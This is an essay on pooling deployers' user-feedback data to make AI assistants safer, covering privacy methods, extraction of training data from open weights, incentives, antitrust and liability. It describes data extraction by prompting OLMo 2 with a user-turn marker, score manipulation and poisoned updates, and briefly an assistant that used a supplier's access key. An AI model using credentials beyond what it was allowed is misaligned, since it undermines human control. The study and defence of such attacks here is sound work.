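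The rule also has two weaknesses that matter for safety. It moves the model towards whichever group is least satisfied, even if that group wants dangerous answers. It also lets a deployer gain weight by under-reporting its scores. If the deployer with a record of 0.8 subtracted 0.5 from every score it reported, its weight would eventually rise from 9% to 94%.

### How close are these groups to real deployers?

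The clients in these experiments resemble deployers only loosely. The 53 annotators were real people, but they all did the same job under the same instructions. Wu and colleagues created their 200 clients by dividing Reddit questions unevenly by subject and counting likes as votes, so the clients have different topics but no distinct groups of users. Kim and colleagues made up their clients' preferences.

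The countries in the survey differ in ways that real users do, and they can disagree on questions such as Germany's influence in Europe. But a small model predicted each country's opinions, partly because no country had answered every question. The assistant also only had to predict or rank a few fixed answers, whereas a pharmacy's assistant has to write a paragraph about warfarin without a list of answers to choose from.

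Real deployers would also run different versions of a model with different hidden instructions, collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as well as comparisons, and hear mainly from unhappy customers. Some would lack the hardware to train even a small selector. None of these experiments tested whether the finished assistant gave fewer dangerous answers. They provide good evidence that the training method works, but only weak evidence that fifty companies could use it to make a safer model.

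### Adding noise to the votes

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one record from the result of a calculation. A randomised procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of possible results O:

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

A small ε means the results look almost the same whatever the record contains, and δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails. With ε at 1 and δ at 0, seeing the result can multiply the odds of any guess about the record by at most e, or about 2.72. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a customer had voted for the warning could become at most 73% sure.

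The simplest way to meet this standard is randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed for surveys in 1965. Before sending a vote, the pharmacy's software randomly decides whether to reverse it. It keeps the true vote with probability:

p = e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

With ε at 1, p is 0.73. If 70% of customers prefer the warning, the share in the noisy data is 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.27, or about 59%. The operator knows p, so it can work backwards:

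true share = (noisy share − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

This recovers the 70%, but less precisely. The standard error is 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 true votes and 3.4 points with 1,000 noisy ones. The pool would need about 5.4 times as many noisy votes to get back to 1.4 points. Clicks are plentiful, so a large pool could often collect that many.

The same noise would hide reports of rare failures. Suppose ten conversations in a million contain a dangerous answer, and each deployer applies randomised response to a yes-or-no flag for danger. About 269,000 conversations would be flagged, nearly all of them falsely, and chance alone would move that total by several hundred, so the ten real cases would be undetectable.

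### PrivDPO

A model trained on noisy votes as if they were true learns weaker preferences than people have. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with PrivDPO, which adds noise during DPO training rather than to the votes.

Each preference pair moves the model's weights along one direction, v, which makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The size of the step is proportional to ψ, a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the model still leans towards the rejected response. If the customer had voted the other way, the step would lie on the same line but point in the opposite direction, with size 1 − ψ. The vote affects nothing else, so only movement along that line needs noise. PrivDPO replaces ψ with one of two values:

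ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability 1 / (e^ε + 1)

At the start of training, ψ is 0.5. With ε at 1, the trainer takes a step of 1.08 in the right direction 73% of the time and in the wrong direction 27% of the time. The average step is 0.5 in the right direction, as in ordinary DPO. If the customer had chosen the other response, the same two steps would be possible with their probabilities swapped, so nobody could be sure of the vote from seeing the step.

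Jiang and colleagues trained models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. The table shows how often each model then ranked new pairs as the annotators had, with ε at 1:

| Model | Ordinary DPO | PrivDPO | Randomised response without correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 62.5% | 59.8% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.8% | 63.6% | 60.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.2% | 64.9% | 62.7% |

The method also worked on larger models with stricter privacy (ε = 0.5). Accuracy was 59.4% for Qwen2.5 with three billion parameters, 63.2% with seven billion, 65.6% with 14 billion and 65.2% with 32 billion. The comparison leaves out ordinary DPO, so it is unclear how much privacy reduced accuracy at the larger sizes. Training took hardly any longer than usual.

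The researchers also tried to guess people's votes from the trained models. Ordinary DPO on HH-RLHF improved their guesses by about 10 percentage points more for training pairs than for new pairs. With PrivDPO at ε = 0.5, that difference was close to zero.

PrivDPO is closer to randomised response than this table suggests. Its steps are algebraically the same as those from reversing votes at random and then correcting the DPO loss for the known reversal rate. The comparison therefore mostly measures how much the correction helps. Chowdhury and colleagues had already proposed this type of correction in 2024.

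A trainer using PrivDPO sees the true votes, and the guarantee weakens each time the trainer reuses one. Because of the equivalence, the pharmacy could instead reverse some votes before sending them. The trainer could then apply the correction without seeing the true votes, and could reuse the votes it received without weakening the guarantee.

### What the noise leaves exposed

Jiang and colleagues designed PrivDPO for cases where the question and both responses are public and only the choice is private. That suits paid annotators who compare answers to a published list of political questions, since their choices could reveal their views. It doesn't suit the pharmacy, because PrivDPO hides only the customer's choice and leaves the question unchanged. A customer's preference for the warning about ibuprofen reveals very little, while the question reveals that their mother takes warfarin.

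The guarantee also covers each record separately. Suppose someone casts 20 votes on political questions, always favoring the same side. If a pool published the noisy votes with ε at 1, there would be a 98% chance that most of them still favored that side.

*Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) aims to protect all of one person's votes together. It first shows why randomised response works poorly for this. If each person casts m votes, each vote can use only ε/m of the privacy budget. For 20 votes and a total ε of 1, the software would keep each true vote with probability 0.512, barely better than a coin toss. The pool would then need about 1,900 times as many votes to estimate the 70% preference as precisely as before.

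Their own method, AUP-RLHF, first averages the changes that each person's votes would make to the model. It then removes unusual averages and adds noise to the combined result. Because each person affects the model only through a single average, the error shrinks as people contribute more votes, whereas with randomised response it grows. Zhang and colleagues report that AUP-RLHF beat other methods with the same guarantee at writing text with a chosen sentiment and at summarising. Zhang and colleagues too treat the questions and responses as public, and their proofs cover only a simplified, linear reward model.

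Protecting the whole record takes a more general method, DP-SGD. The trainer limits how much each example can change the weights, then adds noise to all the weights. Jiang and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-3B with ε at 16, which is a weak guarantee because e¹⁶ is nearly nine million. The model's accuracy reached only 55%, compared with 64% for ordinary DPO and 50% for guessing, and training took six times as long. A pool could do somewhat better by processing many more records at each step, which reduces the noise per record, but none of these studies shows that this would be enough.

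### What released weights can reveal

Keeping customer data in-house may not protect it if a deployer shares the weights of a model trained on it. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *Extracting alignment data in open models* that a model can repeat much of its post-training data to anyone who has the weights. They studied the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2, whose training data is public, so they could check the model's output against it.

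During post-training, developers add markers to show where a user's message begins. Anyone can give an open-weight model only the opening marker, which takes no special skill, and the model will write a user's question, usually followed by an answer. The researchers did this a million times with the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2.

They converted each result and each of the 939,000 examples from the model's supervised fine-tuning into embeddings, then looked for the closest match. They counted a result as memorised if its similarity score was 0.95 or more. They chose that threshold by reading samples, and a different threshold would change the totals.

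In one case the model produced a multiple-choice arithmetic problem with the same sum, the same correct answer and almost the same working as a training example, but with different wrong answers. The similarity between the two was 0.986 when measured with embeddings but only 0.699 when measured by comparing characters, well below the usual threshold of 0.9. Barbero and colleagues estimate that comparing characters misses at least nine in ten of the examples that a model has memorised in this looser sense.

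The extracted text was good enough to train on. The researchers filtered it, used about 930,000 examples to train the smaller OLMo 2 7B, and trained a second copy on the original data for comparison. On a test of general knowledge, the model trained on extracted data scored 60.5% and the one trained on the original data scored 61.2%. The first model was much worse at following precise instructions, scoring 50.3% against 66.2%. Another model, trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, repeated some of those problems word for word.

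This is strong evidence that a company could lose valuable data to a rival, but weaker evidence of a danger to customers. A problem reproduced with different wrong answers is almost as useful to a rival as the original, but if a model changes the drug and the town in a customer's story, the story may no longer identify anyone. Outsiders also couldn't easily tell a real customer from an invented one, because they wouldn't have the pool's files to check against. Models were more likely to reproduce examples that resembled other training data, which may protect unusual conversations. The researchers didn't test preference pairs, the main kind of data in a pool.

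Still, federated learning offers no protection against this kind of extraction, because it changes where training happens, but the weights can still retain what the clients' files contain. If fifty deployers trained an assistant directly on their conversations and released it, anyone could try to extract those conversations from it.

FedBis is safer in this respect because the assistant trains only on the server's questions. But the selector has trained on customers' text, and every member receives a copy of it. A pool that uses FedBis should release the assistant, keep the selector private, and forbid members from probing it.

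### Letting the code visit the data

In a secure workspace, the trainer's code goes to the data. On OpenSAFELY, a British platform for health records, researchers write their code using dummy records, the platform runs it on the real ones, and staff check the results before releasing them. In a feedback pool, trainers could develop their code on invented conversations. The code would then be reviewed and run on the real conversations, on machines with no internet connection.

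The training code could run at each deployer in turn, or the deployers could copy their records into one workspace, as drug companies do with Vivli. A single workspace makes training simpler and lets staff investigate suspicious records, which neither federated learning nor secure aggregation allows. But the custodian holds everyone's conversations, and one break-in could expose them all. Some processors reduce this risk by encrypting a program's memory while it runs and certifying which program is running, although deployers have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

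The hardest part is checking what leaves the workspace. A reviewer can read a table of counts in a few minutes, but nobody would notice hidden data by looking at a model's weights. A model with eight billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes, while a million conversations of 2,000 characters each take up only two gigabytes, so dishonest code could hide the entire pool in the weights. This is a good reason for Vivli's rule that language models must stay inside its workspace.

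A pool could avoid the problem by borrowing the last step of FedBis. It would train a reward model inside the workspace and use it there to rank new responses to invented questions. Only the rankings would leave, and a trainer outside could use them for DPO. They would carry some information about how customers voted but none of the customers' words. The pool could randomly reverse some of the rankings, but this wouldn't give each customer a formal privacy guarantee unless the pool also limited how much one customer could affect the reward model.

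This is probably the best arrangement for the pharmacy, because its warfarin case could influence the shared assistant without the pharmacy handing over the conversation. The main weakness is that a reward model trained on ordinary votes may rank dangerous answers too highly, so pharmacists would still have to check the medical rankings.

| Method | What it protects | From whom | Cost or weakness |
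|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | Raw conversations and votes | The server and other members, unless they can reconstruct data from the updates | Each member needs hardware and staff; released weights may still leak text |
| Secure aggregation, added to federated learning | Each member's update | The server | The server can't trace a poisoned update |
| Sending only scores, as in APPA | Raw conversations and votes | The server and other members | Members can gain influence by misreporting |
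| Randomised response, ε = 1 | One vote | Everyone outside the deployer, including the trainer | About 5.4 times as many votes for the same precision |
| PrivDPO, ε = 1 | One vote | Anyone with the weights, but not the trainer | One to three points of accuracy in tests on small models; questions stay exposed |
| AUP-RLHF | All of one person's votes | Anyone with the weights, but not the trainer | Proofs cover only simple reward models; questions stay exposed |
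| DP-SGD | A whole record, including the question | Anyone with the weights, but not the trainer | Lost most of the benefit of training in one test, and took six times as long |
| Secure workspace | Raw conversations and votes | Trainers and the public, but not the custodian | Expensive hardware and review; nobody can properly check weights that leave |

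## Why would a deployer contribute?

A deployer that contributes bears the full burden of sharing its records, but everyone who uses the result benefits. Most deployers would therefore do better to wait for others to share, especially if the pool releases a model that anyone can download. Ten drug companies that trained models together avoided this problem by keeping the results to themselves. A pool meant to make public models safer can't fully adopt this approach, so someone who gains a lot from the pool, such as a large developer or a government, would probably have to pay deployers to take part.

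### What a deployer gives up

Developers already pay for feedback data, and large ones spend millions on it. Lambert describes a typical $500,000 contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries. A pharmacy couldn't sell its click data for close to that much, because developers are paying for trained people to compare responses from their own models. Its pharmacists' corrections are closer to what developers want. A deployer that has bought comparisons may not be free to share them, since vendors' standard terms often forbid buyers from releasing the data openly.

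The logs also show what a deployer's customers ask for, what they complain about and how demand changes from week to week. The hidden instructions may contain months of work on how to handle difficult requests, and a rival could copy that work quickly.

Keeping quiet about mistakes also protects a deployer. If the pharmacy reports that its assistant gave wrong advice about warfarin, competitors, journalists and lawyers may find out, whereas few people will ever know if it quietly corrects the advice.

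### What it gets back

In return, the pharmacy could learn about a dangerous answer before its own customers see it. It would also get tests to run before each update and perhaps a safer model. It could also gain commercially from cheaper training data, a way to compare its complaint rate with other companies', and something to show a hospital choosing a supplier.

The safety benefits go mostly to people other than the deployer. A customer who avoids a serious bleed gains far more than the pharmacy, which saves money only if the customer would have sued or shopped elsewhere. Companies therefore have stronger reasons to share information that protects their revenue. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three rivals had begun exchanging information to detect Chinese competitors copying their models' abilities. The exchange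 has a security purpose, but it also protects what the companies sell.

### Ten deployers

Suppose ten deployers could each contribute records at a cost of 100, counting staff time, legal risk and lost advantage. Each contribution is worth 25 to every deployer that can use the pool, including the contributor. If all ten can use it, a contribution creates 250 of value for a cost of 100, but the contributor gets back only 25.

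| Number of contributors | Each contributor's net gain | Outsider's gain if anyone can use the pool | Outsider's gain if only contributors can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −75 | 25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 5 | 25 | 125 | 0 |
| 9 | 125 | 225 | 0 |
| 10 | 150 | No outsiders | No outsiders |

If anyone can use the pool, contributing leaves a deployer 75 worse off than staying out, whatever the others do. When the other nine contribute, the tenth gains 150 by contributing and 225 by staying out. All ten would be better off if everyone contributed, but none has a reason to contribute.

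If only contributors can use the pool, the tenth deployer gains 150 by joining and nothing by staying out. But the first few members still lose money, and nobody profits until there are five. The organisers could solve this with a contract that takes effect only once enough deployers have signed it, so no one has to go first.

Real deployers also differ. Suppose one of the ten is a hospital whose records are worth 50 to every member but cost 300 to prepare. If the other nine contribute, the hospital would get 275 from the pool by joining and lose 25 overall, so it stays out. The others then miss records worth 450 to them in total. They would do better to pay the hospital five each, which would turn its loss into a gain of 20.

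### If anyone can download the result

Restricting access works only if outsiders can't get the benefits another way. If the pool's main product is an open-weight model, a deployer that contributed nothing can download it and gain almost as much as a member.

Let s be the share of the pool's benefits that outsiders receive, and k the number of other deployers that have joined. Joining pays if:

25(k + 1) − 100 > s × 25k, which simplifies to s < 1 − 3/k

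When nine other deployers are already in the pool, the last one should join if outsiders get less than two thirds of the benefits. With five others in the pool, it should join only if outsiders get less than 40%. If outsiders get all the benefits, joining is never worthwhile, however many others have joined.

The pool could reserve some benefits for members, such as its tests, its incident records and help with their own modified models. It could also give members new weights six months before everyone else. If each version stays useful for a year, outsiders would then receive about half the benefit. The tenth deployer would gain 150 by joining and 112.5 by waiting. But if only five others had joined, a deployer would gain 50 by joining and 62.5 by waiting, so early access gives deployers a reason to join only when the pool is already fairly large.

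A delay also harms people. If the new weights correct the advice about warfarin, customers of deployers outside the pool will keep getting the old advice for another six months.

### Ten drug companies that trained together

MELLODDY is probably the closest precedent for rivals training a model together on their private data. Ten drug companies started the project in 2019, with EU support, to predict how molecules would behave in laboratory tests. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* describes the platform. The companies shared most of a neural network, but each kept a private final layer that predicted the results of its own tests, so rivals couldn't see what that company was looking for.

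Over three years, the companies trained on billions of results covering more than 20 million molecules, according to Tech.eu's *EU-backed healthcare project rolls out platform for federated learning in drug discovery* (2022). *MELLODDY* (2022) reports that every company improved its own models, although some may have improved only one of the two main types of prediction. The gains were largest in tests of drug safety and of how the body absorbs and removes a drug, perhaps because companies run similar tests for these. This is good evidence that joint training can improve every competitor's predictions, though better predictions don't necessarily lead to better medicines.

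The project also gave members a clear reason to join. Bio-IT World's *MELLODDY Using Federated Learning To Improve Drug Development* (2019) reported that members could freely use any resulting predictions, and outsiders didn't get the trained models. In 2025, AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson and other companies similarly agreed to train OpenFold3, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on their private data and keep the improved version to themselves, even though the original model was open.

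Deployers could copy this design by training a shared reward model and letting each member adapt its own copy. That would give them a reason to contribute, but would do little for people who use an assistant from a deployer outside the pool. Deployers would also face problems that MELLODDY avoided by working with data on molecules, because feedback comes from people, who have privacy rights and can sue. All ten companies in MELLODDY were large enough to employ specialists, while many deployers have nobody who could train a reward model.

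### Paying for what each member adds

A pool could pay members according to how much their records help. The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such gains in 1953. Imagine the members joining one at a time, and measure how much each adds on arrival. A member's Shapley value is the average of that amount over every possible order:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(earlier members and i) − v(earlier members)]

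Here v is the value of a group's combined records. Suppose a pharmacy's records and a hospital's records each reveal 40 dangerous failures, 30 of which appear in both. A coding tool's records reveal 20 others, so the pool has 70 distinct failures.

The pharmacy adds 40 new failures to the pool when it joins before the hospital and 10 when it joins after, so its Shapley value is the average, 25. The hospital's is also 25, and the coding tool's is 20. If the pool had counted each member's failures separately, the pharmacy would have earned twice as much as the coding tool, even though most of its failures were already in the hospital's records.

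To use this method, the operator has to measure v for every possible group of members. Ten members form 1,024 groups, counting the empty one, and fifty form about 10¹⁵. If measuring v means training a model, even ten members would be too many, and the operator would have to estimate the values from a sample of the orders in which members could join.

Members can also cheat. If the pharmacy secretly registered a second member with the same records, the two would earn 30 between them, and the hospital's payment would drop to 20. Payment gives members a reason to invent failures, too. Even if every member is honest, a deployer with a careful, safe service can earn less because it has fewer failures to sell. The pool should therefore also pay for reviewed random samples of conversations, whether or not they contain a failure, and check that every member is a real, separate organisation.

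### Buyers, cooperatives and public money

Journals and research funders have made some scientists share trial data by making it a condition of publication or funding, and large customers could set a similar condition for deployers. In the example, if a health service gave contracts worth 80 each only to deployers that contributed, each would gain 25 + 80 − 100 = 5 by contributing, even if no other deployer did and outsiders could use everything in the pool. The health service would have to check the quality of the records, because otherwise deployers would contribute their least useful ones.

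Regulators could impose a similar condition on high-risk uses. A developer could also write one into the licence for its open weights, but it couldn't easily see which deployers were ignoring the condition. Some deployers would also switch to a rival's model without one.

In a data cooperative, the people who supply the data own the organisation that controls it. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative, lets people store copies of their health records and decide which research projects may use them. A cooperative of chatbot users could collect conversations without asking deployers to give up anything, and would be a better judge of what users consider acceptable. But it would need many members to find rare failures, and volunteers seldom join such schemes in large numbers. Deployers could also form their own cooperative with one vote each, but a cloud company might refuse to supply most of the data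 if a clinic had an equal vote.

Governments can avoid the incentive problem by collecting the data themselves, as France does with compar:IA. The public pays, so it doesn't matter that everyone benefits. But visitors to a government website don't ask the same questions as a pharmacy's customers. A government could instead pay pharmacists to judge answers to common medical questions, then publish the results. Given the vendors' usual terms, it would have to negotiate the right to publish before signing a contract.

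### May rivals share this data?

Competition law allows rivals to share data unless the exchange harms competition, for example by helping them to coordinate prices. American courts condemn price-fixing outright but judge most information exchanges by their likely effects. *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, recommends considering whether the information is strategic, how old it is and whether it identifies individual companies. By that test, sharing last year's total of wrong answers about warfarin would raise little concern, but sharing last week's sales or the instructions for a product that hasn't launched could be a serious problem.

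ITIF also wants regulators to restore a safe harbour for surveys of prices and costs that was in their 1996 policy statements on healthcare. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and each statistic had to come from at least five providers, none supplying more than a quarter of it. The coding tool that supplied 10,000 of 13,000 votes in the earlier example would have broken the last rule. But feedback on answers is much less sensitive than prices, so a pool might not need such strict conditions.

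American regulators withdrew that safe harbour in 2023 and their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, fear of breaking the law now discourages engineers at different AI companies from contacting each other about security problems. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic tested only publicly released models in their 2025 joint safety evaluation, and suggests that competition law may limit work on unreleased ones.

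Others think the companies have more freedom than this. In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief said that the company didn't need a waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that existing law leaves room for joint safety work. Probably most safety data is legal to share, but a cautious company lawyer has little to gain by approving it. The Just Security article, whose writers belong to an organisation that advised on a bill to change the law, acknowledges that rivalry also limits cooperation.

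That bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would protect companies that share information or data about six kinds of AI risk, including help with weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, theft of models and loss of human control. Companies would have to share exclusively for safety, with at most an "insubstantial part" of the activity serving any other purpose. A company that was sued would have to prove that it met this condition and acted in good faith.

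The bill would do little for most records in a feedback pool. Its list doesn't include wrong advice about warfarin, for example. The record of the assistant that used a supplier's access key might qualify if the assistant's behaviour substantially reduced people's control over it. Even then, a company that used the record to train a generally better assistant might fail the exclusive-purpose test.

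Senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). In mid-November, experts were still debating whether the United States should have one. Most of those quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from regulators. One cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that banning competitive bidding protected public safety. A feedback pool is easier to defend because its members don't have to stop competing on anything, and competition law already recognises better products as a benefit.

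The political debate is mostly about a different kind of cooperation. In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for AI companies to slow down together and for legal permission to do so. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Four subscribers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claim the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

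Sharing test results is very different from agreeing to slow down. But the lawsuit shows that customers can sue even when regulators don't object, so official guidance would only partly protect a pool. The pool should avoid rules on when members release products or what they charge. It could also ask the Justice Department to review its plan in advance, which ProMarket says companies often do with proposals to share business information. Just Security objects that these reviews often take months. That is too slow for an emergency but acceptable for a pool that will take a year to set up.

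The EU has no specific exemption for AI safety either. Its general rules allow an agreement that restricts competition if it improves products, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines say that members of a data pool should normally see only their own information and the combined results, and suggest having an independent manager run the pool. A custodian or federated training would fit this advice much better than a shared folder of everyone's logs.

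Restricting the pool to contributors could cause legal trouble in both places. If deployers couldn't compete without the pool, its members might break the law by shutting out a new rival. They could largely avoid this risk by admitting any deployer that contributes on the same terms.

### Could a shared record be used in court?

Suppose a customer follows the assistant's advice, takes ibuprofen with warfarin and bleeds. In an American lawsuit, the customer's lawyer can usually demand the conversation from the pharmacy, whether or not the pharmacy has shared it. If it has, the lawyer could also demand the pool's copy and any analysis attached to it. If another customer had been hurt a month earlier and the pharmacy had reported it to the pool, the report would show that the pharmacy knew about the danger. And if the pharmacy's lawyers wrote the analysis, sharing it with other companies could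 end its legal confidentiality.

Regulators can demand records as well. The day after technology leaders signed a voluntary AI accord at the White House, the Federal Trade Commission decided to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over possible harm to consumers (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). Joining a safety scheme evidently doesn't guarantee lenient treatment. In Europe, new product liability rules that apply from 9 December 2026 treat software as a product and let courts order companies to disclose evidence. If a company refuses, the court can presume that its product was defective.

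The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing loses its value quickly when members fear penalties, lawsuits or competitive harm. A 2015 American law addresses this fear by protecting companies that share information about cyberattacks, but it doesn't cover information about bad medical advice. Its protection expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

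The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 is a better model for a pool. It lets hospitals, pharmacies and other healthcare providers send reports of errors to approved safety organisations, and keeps those reports out of most lawsuits. It doesn't protect the original medical records, so injured patients can still use them. A pharmacy might already be able to report its AI assistant's mistakes this way, but a company that deploys a coding tool could not.

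A similar law for AI would make contributing cheaper without removing the pharmacy's responsibility for what its assistant told the customer. If legal risk made up half of the cost in the ten-deployer example, protection would reduce the total from 100 to 50. A restricted pool would then break even with two members instead of four. The antitrust bill wouldn't have this effect because it deals only with competition law.

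The drawback is that the second injured customer might never learn that the pharmacy had known about the danger. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by ending the protection if a deployer doesn't fix a reported fault within a set time. Deployers would then have a reason to fix faults as well as report them.

### Who would run it, and who would gain most?

Large developers would probably gain the most from a pool that gave everyone equal access. Lambert notes that few organisations have the staff and expertise to make full use of human feedback. A clinic could run the pool's tests, but a large developer could use the records to build a better product and sell it to the clinic. Companies with closed models could do this without releasing anything in return.

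Suppose each contribution in the example is also worth 200 to one large developer. If all ten deployers contribute, the developer gains 2,000 and the deployers together gain 1,500 after costs. The developer could pay each deployer 80, which would make contributing worthwhile for all of them, and still keep 1,200. It could then release the improved weights to everyone, since the deployers would no longer depend on excluding outsiders.

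The developer might want something in return for paying, such as exclusive use of the data, and the records would then help only that company's models. A contract could prevent this by requiring the developer to share the tests and release the weights, but the developer might then pay much less because its rivals could use them too.

Governments and charities could cover some of the difference. The basic costs aren't enormous. If fifty deployers split the price of one small contract for preference data, each would pay $10,000, although the pool would also have to pay for lawyers, engineers and secure computers. Charging by the number of conversations would be fairer to a clinic than charging every deployer the same amount.

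The companies that fund a feedback pool shouldn't decide who gets access to it. YODA is a useful precedent, because drug companies fund it but Yale makes the final decision on requests. A feedback pool could have an independent operator too, with a board that includes small deployers, users and medical experts. Large developers could have seats, but not enough to outvote everyone else. The board should also publish what each funder pays and receives, so that a clinic can see whether its patients' records are making its own assistant safer or mainly improving someone else's product.
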